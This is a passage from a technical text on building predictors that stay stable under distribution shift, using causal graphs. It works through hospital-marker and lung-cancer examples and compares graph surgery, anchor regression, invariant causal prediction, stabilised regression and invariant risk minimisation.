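The prediction from the boundary is ⅓(C + A + B − D). Raising every marker reading by c raises every prediction by c/3 while severity stays the same, which adds c²/9 to the error. The boundary has lower error than the stable blanket while |c| is below √1.5, or about 1.22, which is a little over half the standard deviation of marker readings in the training hospital. It has lower error than the parents until |c| reaches about 2.45.

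The patient from earlier had an exposure of 0.5, a fever of 1.3, a kidney score of −1 and a true severity of 1.5. At the training hospital, the marker read 0.8 and the boundary formula predicted 1.2. At a hospital with c = 3, the same blood would give a reading of 3.8, and the formula would predict 2.2. The stable blanket predicts 0.9 at both hospitals. Its error for this patient is larger than the boundary formula's at the training hospital and slightly smaller at the other one.

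Leaving kidney function out of the formula makes predictions worse at the training hospital but better after a large shift in the marker's calibration. A shift does more damage when the formula relies more heavily on the shifted variable, and leaving out kidney function lowers the marker's weight from ⅓ to 0.2.

Kostin and colleagues find the same pattern in a simplified example about skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. Both causes and one of the symptoms shift by t between two groups of patients. Predicting from the parents gives an error of 1, from the stable blanket 1/2, and from all four variables 1/3 + t²/9. The shifts in the causes add nothing to the error, because the causes are known. Kostin and colleagues also prove that in linear models with additive shifts, the error from a set that d-separates the target from the shift stays constant, while the error from any other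 set grows with the square of the shift, except at coincidental parameter values.

The analysis above assumes the doctor has no data from the second hospital. If the doctor had many marker readings from there and knew that calibration was the only difference, they could estimate c from the average reading, which is 0 at the training hospital. Subtracting c from each reading would bring the boundary's error back to 1/3. The stable blanket excludes the marker, and so loses its information, because the doctor can't correct the readings without such data.

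### Errors after a shift in kidney function

Now suppose both laboratories have the same calibration, but the second hospital specialises in kidney disease, so its patients' kidney scores are higher by c. The arrow from E goes to D instead of B, and the path to severity is E → D → B ← Y.

If the doctor knows neither the marker (B) nor kidney function (D), the path is closed at the marker, so {C, A} is stable. Adding the marker, which is a collider, opens the path, so {C, A, B} is unstable. Adding kidney function as well blocks the path, so {C, A, B, D} is stable again. Adding a variable can therefore destroy or restore stability, so the doctor has to judge the whole set.

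If the records include kidney function, the boundary has an error of 1/3 at every c. The second hospital's marker readings are higher on average, but the formula subtracts exactly the part that comes from the kidneys.

If kidney function is hidden, the doctor cannot see why the marker readings rise by c. The formula 0.4C + 0.4A + 0.2B then overestimates severity by 0.2c on average, so its error is 0.4 + 0.04c², the same as when the laboratory's calibration changed. Latent projection replaces E → D → B with E → B, producing the same graph as a calibration shift.

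A measurement related to the hidden variable can partly make up for not observing it. In the extended example, creatinine is a noisy sum of kidney function and muscle mass. The doctor can use creatinine and muscle mass together to partly detect that the new patients have worse kidneys.

| Variables used | Stable? | Error | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | yes | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
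| C, A, B | no | 0.4 + 0.04c² | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| C, A, B, creatinine, muscle mass | no | 0.375 + c²/64 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| C, A, B, D | yes | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The set with creatinine is unstable because creatinine does not fully determine kidney function. The formula estimates the kidney score partly from the average at the training hospital, which is too low for the new patients. Even so, this set beats {C, A} until |c| reaches about 2.83. Measuring the shifted variable itself would be better still, because the doctor could then use the marker safely.

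### The cost of ignoring unstable variables

The parents and the stable blanket protect against shifts of any size, but few laboratories would be miscalibrated by an unlimited amount. Suppose the doctor knows that |c| is at most m in the example where the marker shifts. Give B − D a weight of w and split the remaining weight equally between exposure and fever. The error is then

½(1 − w)² + w²(1 + c²)

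The error at |c| = m is smallest when w = 1/(3 + 2m²). The largest error is then (1 + m²)/(3 + 2m²), which is below 0.5 for every m. For m = 2, the formula is (5C + 5A + B − D)/11, and its error rises from 0.42 at c = 0 to 0.45 at c = 2. It does better than the stable blanket unless |c| exceeds about 3.08, which is outside the expected range. So if the doctor can put any limit on the shift, giving the marker a small weight is better than dropping it.

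As m grows, the formula moves from the Markov boundary toward the stable blanket. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) describes a similar spectrum for linear models, from ordinary least squares to the causal coefficients. Estimators in between are optimal for shifts up to a certain strength.

Ordinary least squares can itself give an intermediate formula if the training data contain shifts. If half of the patients came from a hospital with c = 2 and half from one with c = −2, a regression on the pooled data would treat the calibration differences as extra noise in the marker and give the same formula, (5C + 5A + B − D)/11. Pfister and colleagues prove that in linear models, under some conditions, the weights on variables outside the stable blanket go to zero as the shifts in the training data grow. They designed stabilised regression for cases where shifts may be stronger in later use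 than in training.

The case for a stable set is also weaker if the average error matters more than the worst error. If c varies across hospitals with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the boundary's average error is 1/3 + s²/9. This is below the stable blanket's 0.5 if s is less than 1.22, although a few hospitals may have much larger errors.

Subbaswamy and colleagues found a trade-off between average accuracy and stability in 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals and weather. They trained models on one season and tested them on the other three. One model used all the weather features, and another used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had picked as stable using data from all four seasons. The model with all the features had a lower mean squared error on average (51 against 58), but its errors varied more, with a gap of 105 between the highest and the lowest, compared with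 35 for the stable model. Someone who had to plan for the worst season might therefore prefer the stable model.

Dropping every unstable variable can be a mistake, even when the goal is to minimize worst-case error. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor if the possible environments include shifts strong enough to make the excluded variables useless. They also construct an example where this condition fails. In a medical version of that example, half of all patients have an infection. An old test kit always gives the right result, and a new one is wrong 10% of the time. Hospitals differ in how they choose a kit for each patient, and the choice may depend on whether the patient is infected.

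The choice of kit is then a shifted child of infection, and the test result is a descendant of that choice. The stable blanket excludes both, so a predictor restricted to it can use only the overall infection rate of 50%, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. But the test is right at least 90% of the time in every hospital, so a predictor that uses the result and the type of kit can keep its error at or below 0.09 everywhere. The probability of infection given a test result changes between hospitals, but never enough to make the result useless. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) similarly reports that, for predictors that also use interventional distributions, using all of the stable information can give a larger worst-case error than using part of it.

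A mistake in the graph can also make the chosen set too small. Kühne and colleagues tested their methods on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and several light sensors. They built a yes-or-no target from one infrared sensor and let a simulated opponent choose settings that altered two other sensors. In a graph based on published information, the stable blanket contained only the lamp's colour settings. Tests on the training data contradicted some of the independences that graph implied, perhaps because background light affected all the sensors. Adding a hidden common cause to the graph brought two more sensors into the stable blanket, and the larger set predicted the target better.

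## When no set of observed variables is stable

If E has no arrow into the target and all of the target's parents are observed, the parents form a stable set. If either condition fails, there may be no stable set at all, and even the empty set, which means predicting the training average for everyone, can be unstable. Tracing the paths from E to the target Y shows three ways this can happen:

- **E → Y.** No set of variables can block this arrow.
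- **E → H → Y, where H is hidden.** Only H could block this path, and the doctor cannot condition on it. Latent projection turns the path into E → Y.
- **E → X → Y, where a hidden variable H also affects both X and Y.** If X is unknown, the chain is open. If X is known, it is a collider on the path E → X ← H → Y, which opens.

The third case is common in medicine. Hospitals differ in how much of a drug they give (X), the drug affects recovery (Y), and sicker patients (H) receive more of it and recover more slowly.

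### A graph where only the empty set is stable

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a tool for diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records leave out, raises the risk of cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so E has an arrow into aspirin. Two paths lead from E to cancer:

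- E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer
- E → aspirin → pain ← cancer

If the tool uses neither aspirin use nor pain as an input, a collider closes each path. Conditioning on aspirin use opens the first path, where it is a collider. Conditioning on pain opens both paths, because pain is a collider on the second and a descendant of aspirin use. Conditioning on both variables leaves the first path open. The empty set is therefore the only stable one, and a tool restricted to it would give every patient the same probability of cancer.

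### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this by predicting from an interventional distribution, a method they call graph surgery. It has four steps:

1. Write the joint distribution as a product of causal factors: P(smoking) · P(cancer | smoking) · P(aspirin | smoking) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).
2. Delete the factor that differs between hospitals, P(aspirin | smoking). This corresponds to an imaginary intervention that sets each patient's aspirin use to what it already is.
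3. Sum over the hidden variable, smoking. The first two factors become P(cancer), which leaves P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).
4. Divide by the total over "cancer" and "no cancer", so that the two probabilities add up to 1.

The result is

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) = P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin) / Σ P(cancer′) · P(pain | cancer′, aspirin)

where the sum runs over both possible values of cancer′. Both factors are the same in every hospital, and the training records are enough to estimate them.

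Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have cancer. Among patients with cancer, 80% have chest pain without aspirin and 60% with it. Among patients without cancer, 20% have chest pain without aspirin and 10% with it. The first hospital gives aspirin to all smokers and nobody else, and the second gives it to all non-smokers and nobody else. A patient who takes aspirin and still has pain has a 72% chance of cancer at the first hospital and 40% at the second. Graph surgery gives an estimate of 60% at both, which would be exactly right only at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking.

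| Predictor, trained at the first hospital | Mean squared error at the first | At the second |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set (always 20%) | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Ordinary prediction from pain and aspirin | 0.113 | 0.143 |
| Graph surgery | 0.121 | 0.116 |

Surgery is slightly worse than ordinary prediction at the first hospital because it ignores aspirin use as evidence about smoking. It still treats pain as more worrying in someone who has taken a painkiller.

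### When the data determine the surgery predictor

Hidden variables can make an interventional distribution impossible to compute from training data. If sicker patients receive more of a drug and nobody records how sick they are, the records may not show whether the drug works. An ineffective drug given mostly to patients who were recovering anyway could produce the same data as an effective one.

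More measurements can solve this problem. Suppose the dose X affects recovery Y only through the drug's concentration in the blood, Z, and the hidden severity does not affect Z directly. This is called the front-door graph. Again no set is stable, not even the empty one, because E → X → Z → Y is open when nothing is known and learning X or Z opens the path through the hidden severity. But surgery gives

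P(Y | Z, do(X)) = Σ P(Y | x′, Z) · P(x′)

where the sum runs over the doses x′ in the training data. For each concentration, the doctor finds the chance of recovery at each dose and averages these chances, weighting each dose by how common it was.

An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, finds such a formula or determines that none exists. Because using more variables can make the distribution impossible to compute, Subbaswamy and colleagues try every set of the remaining variables and keep the computable predictor with the lowest error on held-out training data. They prove that any prediction from a stable set can also be written as a surgery predictor, so surgery works wherever variable selection does and in some cases where it doesn't.

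Surgery can be possible even when E acts on the target. If cancer rates differ between hospitals, the method also deletes P(cancer) and keeps only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). But deleting P(cancer) amounts to treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand. The patient with pain despite aspirin would then get an 86% probability of cancer, which is far too high wherever cancer is rare.

The method described so far requires a causal graph, but *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) extends it to a partial graph learned from data from several environments, with some edge directions unknown. The developer chooses which shifts to guard against, and the algorithm accepts a predictor only if every graph consistent with the partial one gives the same formula for it.

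### Experiments with graph surgery

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated linear versions of the cancer graph 500 times, testing each in 100 environments with very different prescribing policies. They compared surgery with ordinary least squares and with a method that searches the data for a stable set. The search should have returned the empty set, but it chose all the variables in 70% of the runs, even with data from ten environments. Surgery had data from only one. Only surgery's error was consistently stable, but least squares was more accurate in environments close to the training ones.

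The results on real data were less favorable. For the bike-rental records, they guessed a graph in which hidden time-related factors affect both weather and rentals, and the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind differ by season. No set is stable in this graph. For each of two years, they tested on each season after training on the other three, which gave eight tests. Surgery had the lowest error in three of them, but its average error was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for least squares and 38.3 for the stable-set search. Its largest error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for least squares. This is disappointing for a method meant to protect against bad cases, though an error in the guessed graph may be the cause.

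### Three levels of stable predictors

In their later paper on stability and performance, Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange stable predictors in a hierarchy by how precisely each can remove an unstable arrow.

1. **Conditioning** chooses which variables to use. It often has to give up reliable information along with the unreliable.
2. **Intervening**, as in graph surgery, deletes all the arrows into a variable.
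3. **Counterfactuals** ask what value a variable would have had if one of its causes had been different. They can delete a single arrow and leave the others.

Each level includes the one before it. The fever-reducing drug from the infection example shows what the second level adds to the first. Let the dose be T = kY + e, where k depends on the hospital's policy, and let fever be A = Y − T + e at every hospital. If exposure, dose and fever are the only measurements, the stable blanket is exposure alone, with an error of 1, because the dose is a shifted child of severity and fever is a descendant of the dose. But A + T equals Y + e, the fever the patient would have had without the drug. Surgery on the dose combines this quantity with exposure and reduces the error to 0.5 at every hospital.

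The third level, counterfactuals, matters when an intervention would remove a stable relationship along with an unstable one. Suppose hospitals differ in how strongly severity affects the number of tests a patient gets, while a hidden trait affects both severity and testing in the same way everywhere. Intervening on the number of tests would remove the effects of both severity and the hidden trait on testing, but a counterfactual would remove only the effect of severity. However, counterfactuals require assumptions about the form of the equations, and even then the training data may not determine them.

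The information that a stable predictor gives up is most useful where the unstable arrow is strongest. At a hospital with k = 10, the severity can be inferred almost exactly from the dose. A predictor fitted to that hospital's policy would have an error of about 0.01, while the surgery predictor's error would still be 0.5.

### Stable blankets with hidden variables

Conditioning is the only one of the three levels that always gives a predictor computable from training data, so it's useful to know which sets remain stable when some variables are hidden. Xiang extends the stable blanket to this case. The basic version assumes that E has no arrow into the target's district (the target and everything joined to it by bidirected edges). The third case at the start of this section shows that it isn't enough for E to have no arrow into the target itself.

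Even under this assumption, E can reach the target through the district of one of its children, along a path such as

E → W₂ ↔ W₁ ← Y

Xiang calls the variables between E and Y an intervened sub-district. Each of them is a collider on this path, so knowing them all leaves the path open. To close it, the doctor must leave out at least one of them, along with all its descendants. The omitted variable must not be an ancestor of the target, because leaving out an ancestor could open another path.

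Leaving out different variables can give different stable sets. In the infection example with kidney function hidden, the marker B and creatinine K share a hidden cause. Suppose the second hospital uses a different creatinine test, so that the path is E → K ↔ B ← Y. Leaving out creatinine gives the set {C, A, B}, with an error of 0.4. Without the marker, creatinine doesn't help predict severity, so leaving out the marker gives {C, A}, with an error of 0.5. Both sets are stable, and the first is better because its error is lower.

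Xiang suggests leaving out the candidate farthest from the target, since this tends to keep more variables. But in another of Xiang's examples, each of the two possible sets contains variables that the other lacks, so the graph alone does not show which predicts better. If there are no intervened sub-districts, the whole Markov boundary is stable.

Xiang also relaxes the assumption about the target's district. E may have an arrow into the district if every such path from E to the target contains a collider that the doctor can safely leave out. In the recovery example, the graph is Y ↔ W ← P, where Y is recovery time, W is time on the walking test and P is knee pain. If the second hospital uses a longer walking course, the path is E → W ↔ Y, and leaving out W closes it. If W also affected Y directly, leaving out W would not help, and no set would be stable.

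### An unstable set that always beats using nothing

Now suppose the walking course is the same but the second hospital's patients are frailer, so the mean of the hidden frailty H rises by c. Frailty affects recovery directly, so this is the second case from the start of the section, and no set is stable. The usual formula, (W − P)/2, has an error of H/2 plus noise. This error has mean c/2 and variance 1.5, so the mean squared error is 1.5 + c²/4. A doctor who ignored both measurements and predicted the training average would have a mean squared error of 2 + c².

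The unstable set is therefore better at every value of c. Frailer patients walk more slowly, so using the walking test partly corrects for the shift, which someone who ignores the test cannot detect.

The table compares this shift with a walking course that adds c to everyone's time.

| Prediction | Error if frailty rises by c | Error if the course adds c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uses nothing) | 2 + c² | 2 |
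| (W − P)/2 | 1.5 + c²/4 | 1.5 + c²/4 |
| W − P | 2 | 2 + c² |

The last formula, W − P, gives the walking test its full weight. If frailty shifts, W − P rises by as much as recovery time does, so the formula's error stays at 2. If the course changes, the prediction changes by the full change in walking time. None of the three formulas has a bounded error under both shifts. The doctor can't tell which shift has occurred from the new patients' walking times and knee pain, because W and P have the same joint distribution in both cases. The doctor would need to know something about the hospital, or see how long some of its patients took to recover.

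### Anchor regression and shifts of limited size

If the training data come from several environments, the differences between them suggest which shifts to expect. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) uses these differences to protect against similar shifts up to a chosen size. The method needs an "anchor", a variable such as the hospital or the year that no other variable in the model affects. The anchor may affect the predictors, the target and hidden variables, so the method can be used where no set is stable.

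For separate environments such as hospitals, anchor regression chooses the linear formula that minimises

Σ qₑ σₑ² + γ Σ qₑ μₑ²

Here qₑ is environment e's share of the training data, and μₑ and σₑ² are the mean and variance of the residuals in that environment. The first sum measures how much the formula's errors vary among patients of the same hospital. The second measures how far off the formula is on average for each hospital, and γ (gamma) sets the penalty for this.

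With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between the hospitals' averages. With γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, it penalizes nonzero average residuals in each hospital more heavily, and the errors for individual patients get larger.

Suppose the recovery data come equally from two hospitals, one with a mean frailty of 1 and the other with a mean of −1. For a formula w(W − P), the variance within each hospital is (1 − w)² + 1 + w² and the squared mean residual is (1 − w)². Anchor regression therefore minimises

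1 + w² + (1 − w)²(1 + γ)

which gives w = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). The formula's error at a hospital with mean frailty c is the same expression with c² in place of γ. Choosing γ = 4 thus minimises the error at c = 2, which is also the largest error for any shift up to that size.

| γ | w | Error at c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
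| 4 | 5/6 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.97 |
| very large | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, the quantity that anchor regression minimises equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts that point in directions seen in training and are up to √γ times as large. They also give an example where the hidden cause shifts and the correct causal coefficient predicts worse, at every size of shift, than least squares or anchor regression with γ = 5. The causal coefficient protects against interventions on the predictor, but in this example the shift is in the hidden cause.

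According to *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), the method gives up the ability to infer causal effects when the anchor directly affects the target or hidden variables. The user also has to choose γ without knowing from the training data how large future shifts will be. If all the variables are normally distributed, setting γ to 3.84, for example, minimises the error level that only 5% of environments like those in training would exceed.

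In the bike-rental tests, anchor regression with season as the anchor had the lowest error, or tied for it, in five of the eight cases. Its average error was 33.5 and its largest was 46.7, both lower than those of the other three methods. Subbaswamy and colleagues thought limited shifts were a reasonable assumption for these data, but preferred fully stable predictors where safety is critical and the new environment could be very different.

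A single γ can be inefficient when large shifts are rare. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. Because the penalty averages over environments, covering the rare shifts takes a γ of at least 10. This also guards against shifts of size 3 in the common direction, which never occurred, and makes predictions worse in ordinary environments. Londschien averages the penalty over only the worst-predicted fraction of environments. If that fraction is 10%, γ = 1 is enough.

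He tested this on New York taxi fares, training on about six million trips from July 2019 and predicting fares in April 2020, during the pandemic. With pickup zones as the environments, the new method had a similar average error to ordinary anchor regression but lower errors in the worst tenth of zones.

Raising γ prepares a model for larger shifts only in directions estimated from the training environments. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes the same limit for a related method. If the two training hospitals differ only in frailty, a large γ leads to the formula W − P. Its error stays at 2 however frail the next hospital's patients are, but rises to 11 if that hospital's walking course adds 3 to everyone's time.

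## Finding stable variables and features in data from several environments

Anchor regression uses the differences between training environments to set the degree of protection against shifts. An analyst can also use these differences to find stable sets of variables without knowing the causal graph. If a set is stable, regressing severity on it gives the same coefficients at every hospital, apart from sampling error. An analyst with severity records from several hospitals can therefore fit the regression at each one and compare the coefficients.

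### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues use such comparisons to look for the direct causes of a target. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, test whether its relationship with the target is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the variables that all of these subsets share.

A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

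At the 95% confidence level, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning any variable that is not a direct cause. This holds if no environment changes the target's own equation and the table includes all the direct causes. The set of direct causes is then stable, so it passes its test at least 95% of the time. The method returns only the variables shared by all the passing subsets, so whenever the set of direct causes passes, every returned variable is a direct cause. Errors in testing the other subsets therefore don't affect the guarantee, which also doesn't require faithfulness.

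Because of this guarantee, the method often returns nothing. The table shows what it would do with data from two hospitals in the infection example if every test gave the right answer. The five candidate variables form 32 subsets.

| What differs between the hospitals | Subsets that pass | Variables returned | Passing subset with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker (B) | the 16 without B | none | C, A |
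| Crowding (G) | the 24 with G or C | none | C, A, B, D |
| Exposure (C) | the 16 with C | C | C, A, B, D |
| Exposure and marker | the 8 with C and without B | C | C, A |

If only the marker's calibration differs between the hospitals, severity has the same distribution at both, so the empty set passes and the passing sets share no variable. If crowding differs, the empty set fails, but crowding alone and exposure alone both pass, so again the passing sets share no variable. The method finds exposure only when the hospitals differ in exposure itself, for example because one serves a town with an outbreak.

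With perfect tests, adding environments never shortens the list of causes the method can identify, and merging environments never lengthens it. With a single environment, every subset of variables passes, so the list is empty. The method also returns nothing when every subset fails, which can happen if the environments change the target's own equation.

An analyst who wants predictions should not use the returned variables as the predictor set. In the second row of the table, the method returns the empty set, which is unstable, so a doctor who used the average severity in an uncrowded district as the prediction would be wrong in a crowded one. Even when the method returns exposure, predicting from it gives an error of 1, while other passing subsets give errors of 0.5 or 1/3.

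In simulations covering 100 scenarios, invariant causal prediction kept its rate of false findings at or below the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some scenarios. But it did best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, while a method that exploits non-normal noise did best in 54.

### The gene-deletion experiment

Peters and colleagues also tested the method on yeast, using measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other consisted of 1,479 samples, each from a strain with one gene deleted.

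To test whether gene X affects gene Y, they left out the strain without Y, because deleting Y would have changed the equation for Y, the target. They also left out the strain without X, which they then used to check the prediction. They counted a predicted effect as correct if Y's activity in the strain without X fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast.

Testing every subset of thousands of genes is impossible, so the analysis first picked ten promising candidates for each target and considered subsets of at most three. The method reported eight effects, of which six were correct. Random guesses would be correct 9.2% of the time. Each competing method got at most two of its eight strongest predictions right.

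Eight is very few, given that there were about nine million pairs to check and roughly one in eleven met the criterion. When Peters and colleagues loosened a requirement on how well the model had to fit, the method reported 21 effects, of which nine were correct. The experiment supports the claim that the method's findings are unusually reliable, but it also shows that the method finds very few effects.

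An analyst with only one data set can sometimes create environments by splitting it on a variable that is not an effect of the target. Peters and colleagues did this to predict which of 4,739 American pupils would earn a bachelor's degree. They separated pupils living within ten miles of a four-year college from those living farther away. Of 8,192 subsets of the predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. At the 90% confidence level, only a pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had effects distinguishable from zero. The analysis assumes that distance does not directly affect who earns a degree. This is doubtful because living near a college makes attending cheaper.

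### Proving stability where the target is missing

The tests above need severity records from every hospital, but often the new hospital has supplied only its patients' other measurements. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) showed that an analyst can sometimes still prove that a set of variables will be stable there.

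Suppose the first hospital's records cover several seasons, and its doctors find three patterns:

- Severity differs between seasons.
- Among patients with the same exposure, severity does not differ between seasons.
- Among patients with equally severe infections, the marker does not differ between seasons.

Infections cannot change the season, so the first two patterns imply that the season affects severity through exposure. They also rule out a hidden common cause of exposure and severity. If there were one, exposure would be a collider on the path season → exposure ← hidden cause → severity, and conditioning on exposure would make severity depend on the season.

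The third pattern rules out both an arrow from the marker into severity and a hidden cause that they share. Either one would make severity a collider between exposure and the marker, so knowing severity would connect the marker to the season. Exposure is therefore the only recorded variable with an arrow into severity. If the new hospital does not affect severity directly, exposure alone is a stable set.

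Comparing seasons would not have been enough. Exposure and the marker together are also stable across seasons, because the laboratory uses the same calibration all year. A method that assumed the same stability across hospitals could keep the marker and fail at hospitals with a different calibration.

Magliacane and colleagues automate this reasoning with a program that proves logical statements. They rank all subsets by their error in the training data. Starting with the lowest error, they use the program to check whether the test results and the assumptions together imply that the subset d-separates the target from the new environment. They predict from the first subset for which they get a proof. If they get no proof for any subset, they make no prediction.

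Magliacane and colleagues assume that faithfulness holds, that the new environment does not directly affect the target, and that any independence involving the target in the old environments also holds in the new one. They think these assumptions are reasonable for gene deletions, because a deletion should directly affect only the deleted gene's activity.

They generated 200 random systems of three variables with hidden causes, and the method gave an answer in 121 of them. It predicted better than ordinary feature selection when the shifts were large, but seemed to do worse when they were small. They then tried the method on blood measurements from 441 ordinary mice and about ten mice for each of 13 gene deletions. In 1,000 small prediction tasks drawn from these data, it gave no answer in 170 and otherwise performed about as well as ordinary feature selection. The search was slow and could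 handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

### Averaging over stable sets

Stabilised regression, by Pfister and colleagues, needs outcomes from every training environment but handles more variables. It keeps the subsets that predict best among those that pass a stability test, and averages their predictions:

1. Fit a regression on each subset and test whether it is the same in all environments.
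2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Among the rest, find the subset with the lowest error, and keep every other subset whose error is close to it.
4. Give the kept subsets equal weight and all others a weight of zero.

A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, determines what counts as close in step 3.

In the infection example with differently calibrated laboratories, the 16 subsets without the marker pass. Four of these tie for the lowest error, 0.5: exposure and fever alone, or with crowding, kidney function or both. With unlimited data, all four give the formula ½C + ½A, so averaging them changes nothing. With limited data, the four estimates differ slightly, and averaging reduces the risk of relying on a subset that looked best by chance.

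Beyond about 15 variables there are too many subsets to try, so Pfister and colleagues first screen the variables and then sample subsets at random. They simulated 1,000 systems with eleven variables each, using shifts up to ten times larger in testing than in training. The stable blanket differed from the Markov boundary in 458 systems. Stabilised regression performed well in those systems, and it also outperformed another method designed for shifts of any size, whose estimates varied more from sample to sample.

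They also used real data to search for genes that work together. The data came from 315 liver samples from mice on a low-fat or a high-fat diet, with protein levels for 3,939 genes. The target was the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, and the two diets were the environments. They used correlation to narrow the other genes to 50, then sampled 5,000 subsets of at most six of these genes.

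Running the method with and without the stability test separated genes that had the same relationship with Hmgcs1 on both diets from genes that predicted it well on at least one diet but in different ways on each. Many of the selected genes were already known to belong to the cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. A few appeared in both groups, which Pfister and colleagues attribute to differences between the diets that were too weak to show which group they belonged in.

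This is evidence that the method finds related genes, but the study did not test the method's predictions on a third diet. Across seven pathways, stabilised regression usually recovered known members at least as well as other methods. But with protein data, ranking genes by correlation often did very well too.

### Environments that are too few or too similar

When the training environments are too similar, unstable subsets pass the tests. Suppose two laboratories' calibrations differ by 0.5 and each hospital supplies 50 patients. A test at the 5% level would miss the instability of the full boundary {C, A, B, D} about seven times in ten. With 500 patients per hospital, the test would almost always detect it.

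When a test misses an instability, invariant causal prediction becomes more conservative, because it keeps only the variables common to all subsets that pass, and an additional subset can only shorten that list. Stabilised regression becomes less conservative, because it gives weight to the Markov boundary, which has the lowest error in the training data, once the boundary passes the test. This makes its predictions vulnerable to larger shifts. The method of Magliacane and colleagues abstains if the environments provide too little information for a proof, but if a test misses a weak dependence, the method can treat the variables as independent and produce a false proof.

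Some newer methods replace the pass-or-fail test with a score. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, look for subsets with a low value of

average loss + λ · (variance of the loss across environments)

where λ sets how much stability matters. They train a generative model on plausible subsets to guide the search, so they don't have to try every combination. However, they calculate each environment's loss with a predictor fitted to that environment. In the infection example, such a predictor would absorb the local calibration and have an error of 1/3 at every hospital, so the variance would be zero even though the boundary is unstable. They also use scores based on invariant causal prediction to guide the search, which might catch such a case.

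### Learning the features themselves

All these methods start from a table whose columns are meaningful variables. An image is a grid of pixels, and no subset of pixels corresponds to "the shape of a cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so the network learns to recognise the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows are on pasture in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

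Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same everywhere. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns a picture into features, w the final layer that turns features into a prediction, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best possible final layer for Φ in every training environment.

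If Φ includes the landscape, the best final layer w gives the landscape more weight in the country where it is more informative, so no single w is best in both countries. Features of the animal's shape can satisfy the condition.

This problem is hard to solve directly because every candidate Φ requires finding the best final layer in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead. They let Φ produce the prediction itself, multiply it by a number w fixed at 1, and minimise

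Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero in an environment if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss there. Setting λ = 0 gives standard training.

With squared error, invariant risk minimisation requires only that the average severity for given features be the same at every hospital. Invariant causal prediction also requires the residuals to have the same variance. If severity were harder to predict at one hospital, the residuals would have a larger variance there, and invariant causal prediction would reject even the true cause.

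### How invariant risk minimisation fails

The penalty can miss a shift in very simple data. The earlier example had equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, one with marker readings 2 too high and the other 2 too low. Standard training on this data gives the unstable formula (5C + 5A + B − D)/11. Its predictions are too high at one hospital and too low at the other, but rescaling them would not reduce the error at either one, so the penalty is zero. The formula also has a lower error than the stable blanket (0.45 compared with 0.5), so invariant risk minimisation gives the same formula as standard training at every λ.

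If the formula can include a constant, the same failure occurs for any two calibrations, because some constant makes the two hospitals' errors equal and opposite. A third hospital with a different calibration solves the problem in this example, because no constant can make all three errors the same size.

*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proves that different methods miss different patterns of shift. Invariant risk minimisation misses shifts of −1, 1 and 1 in three environments. The paper's own method detects these but can miss shifts of 1, −1 and 0, which invariant risk minimisation and invariant causal prediction both detect.

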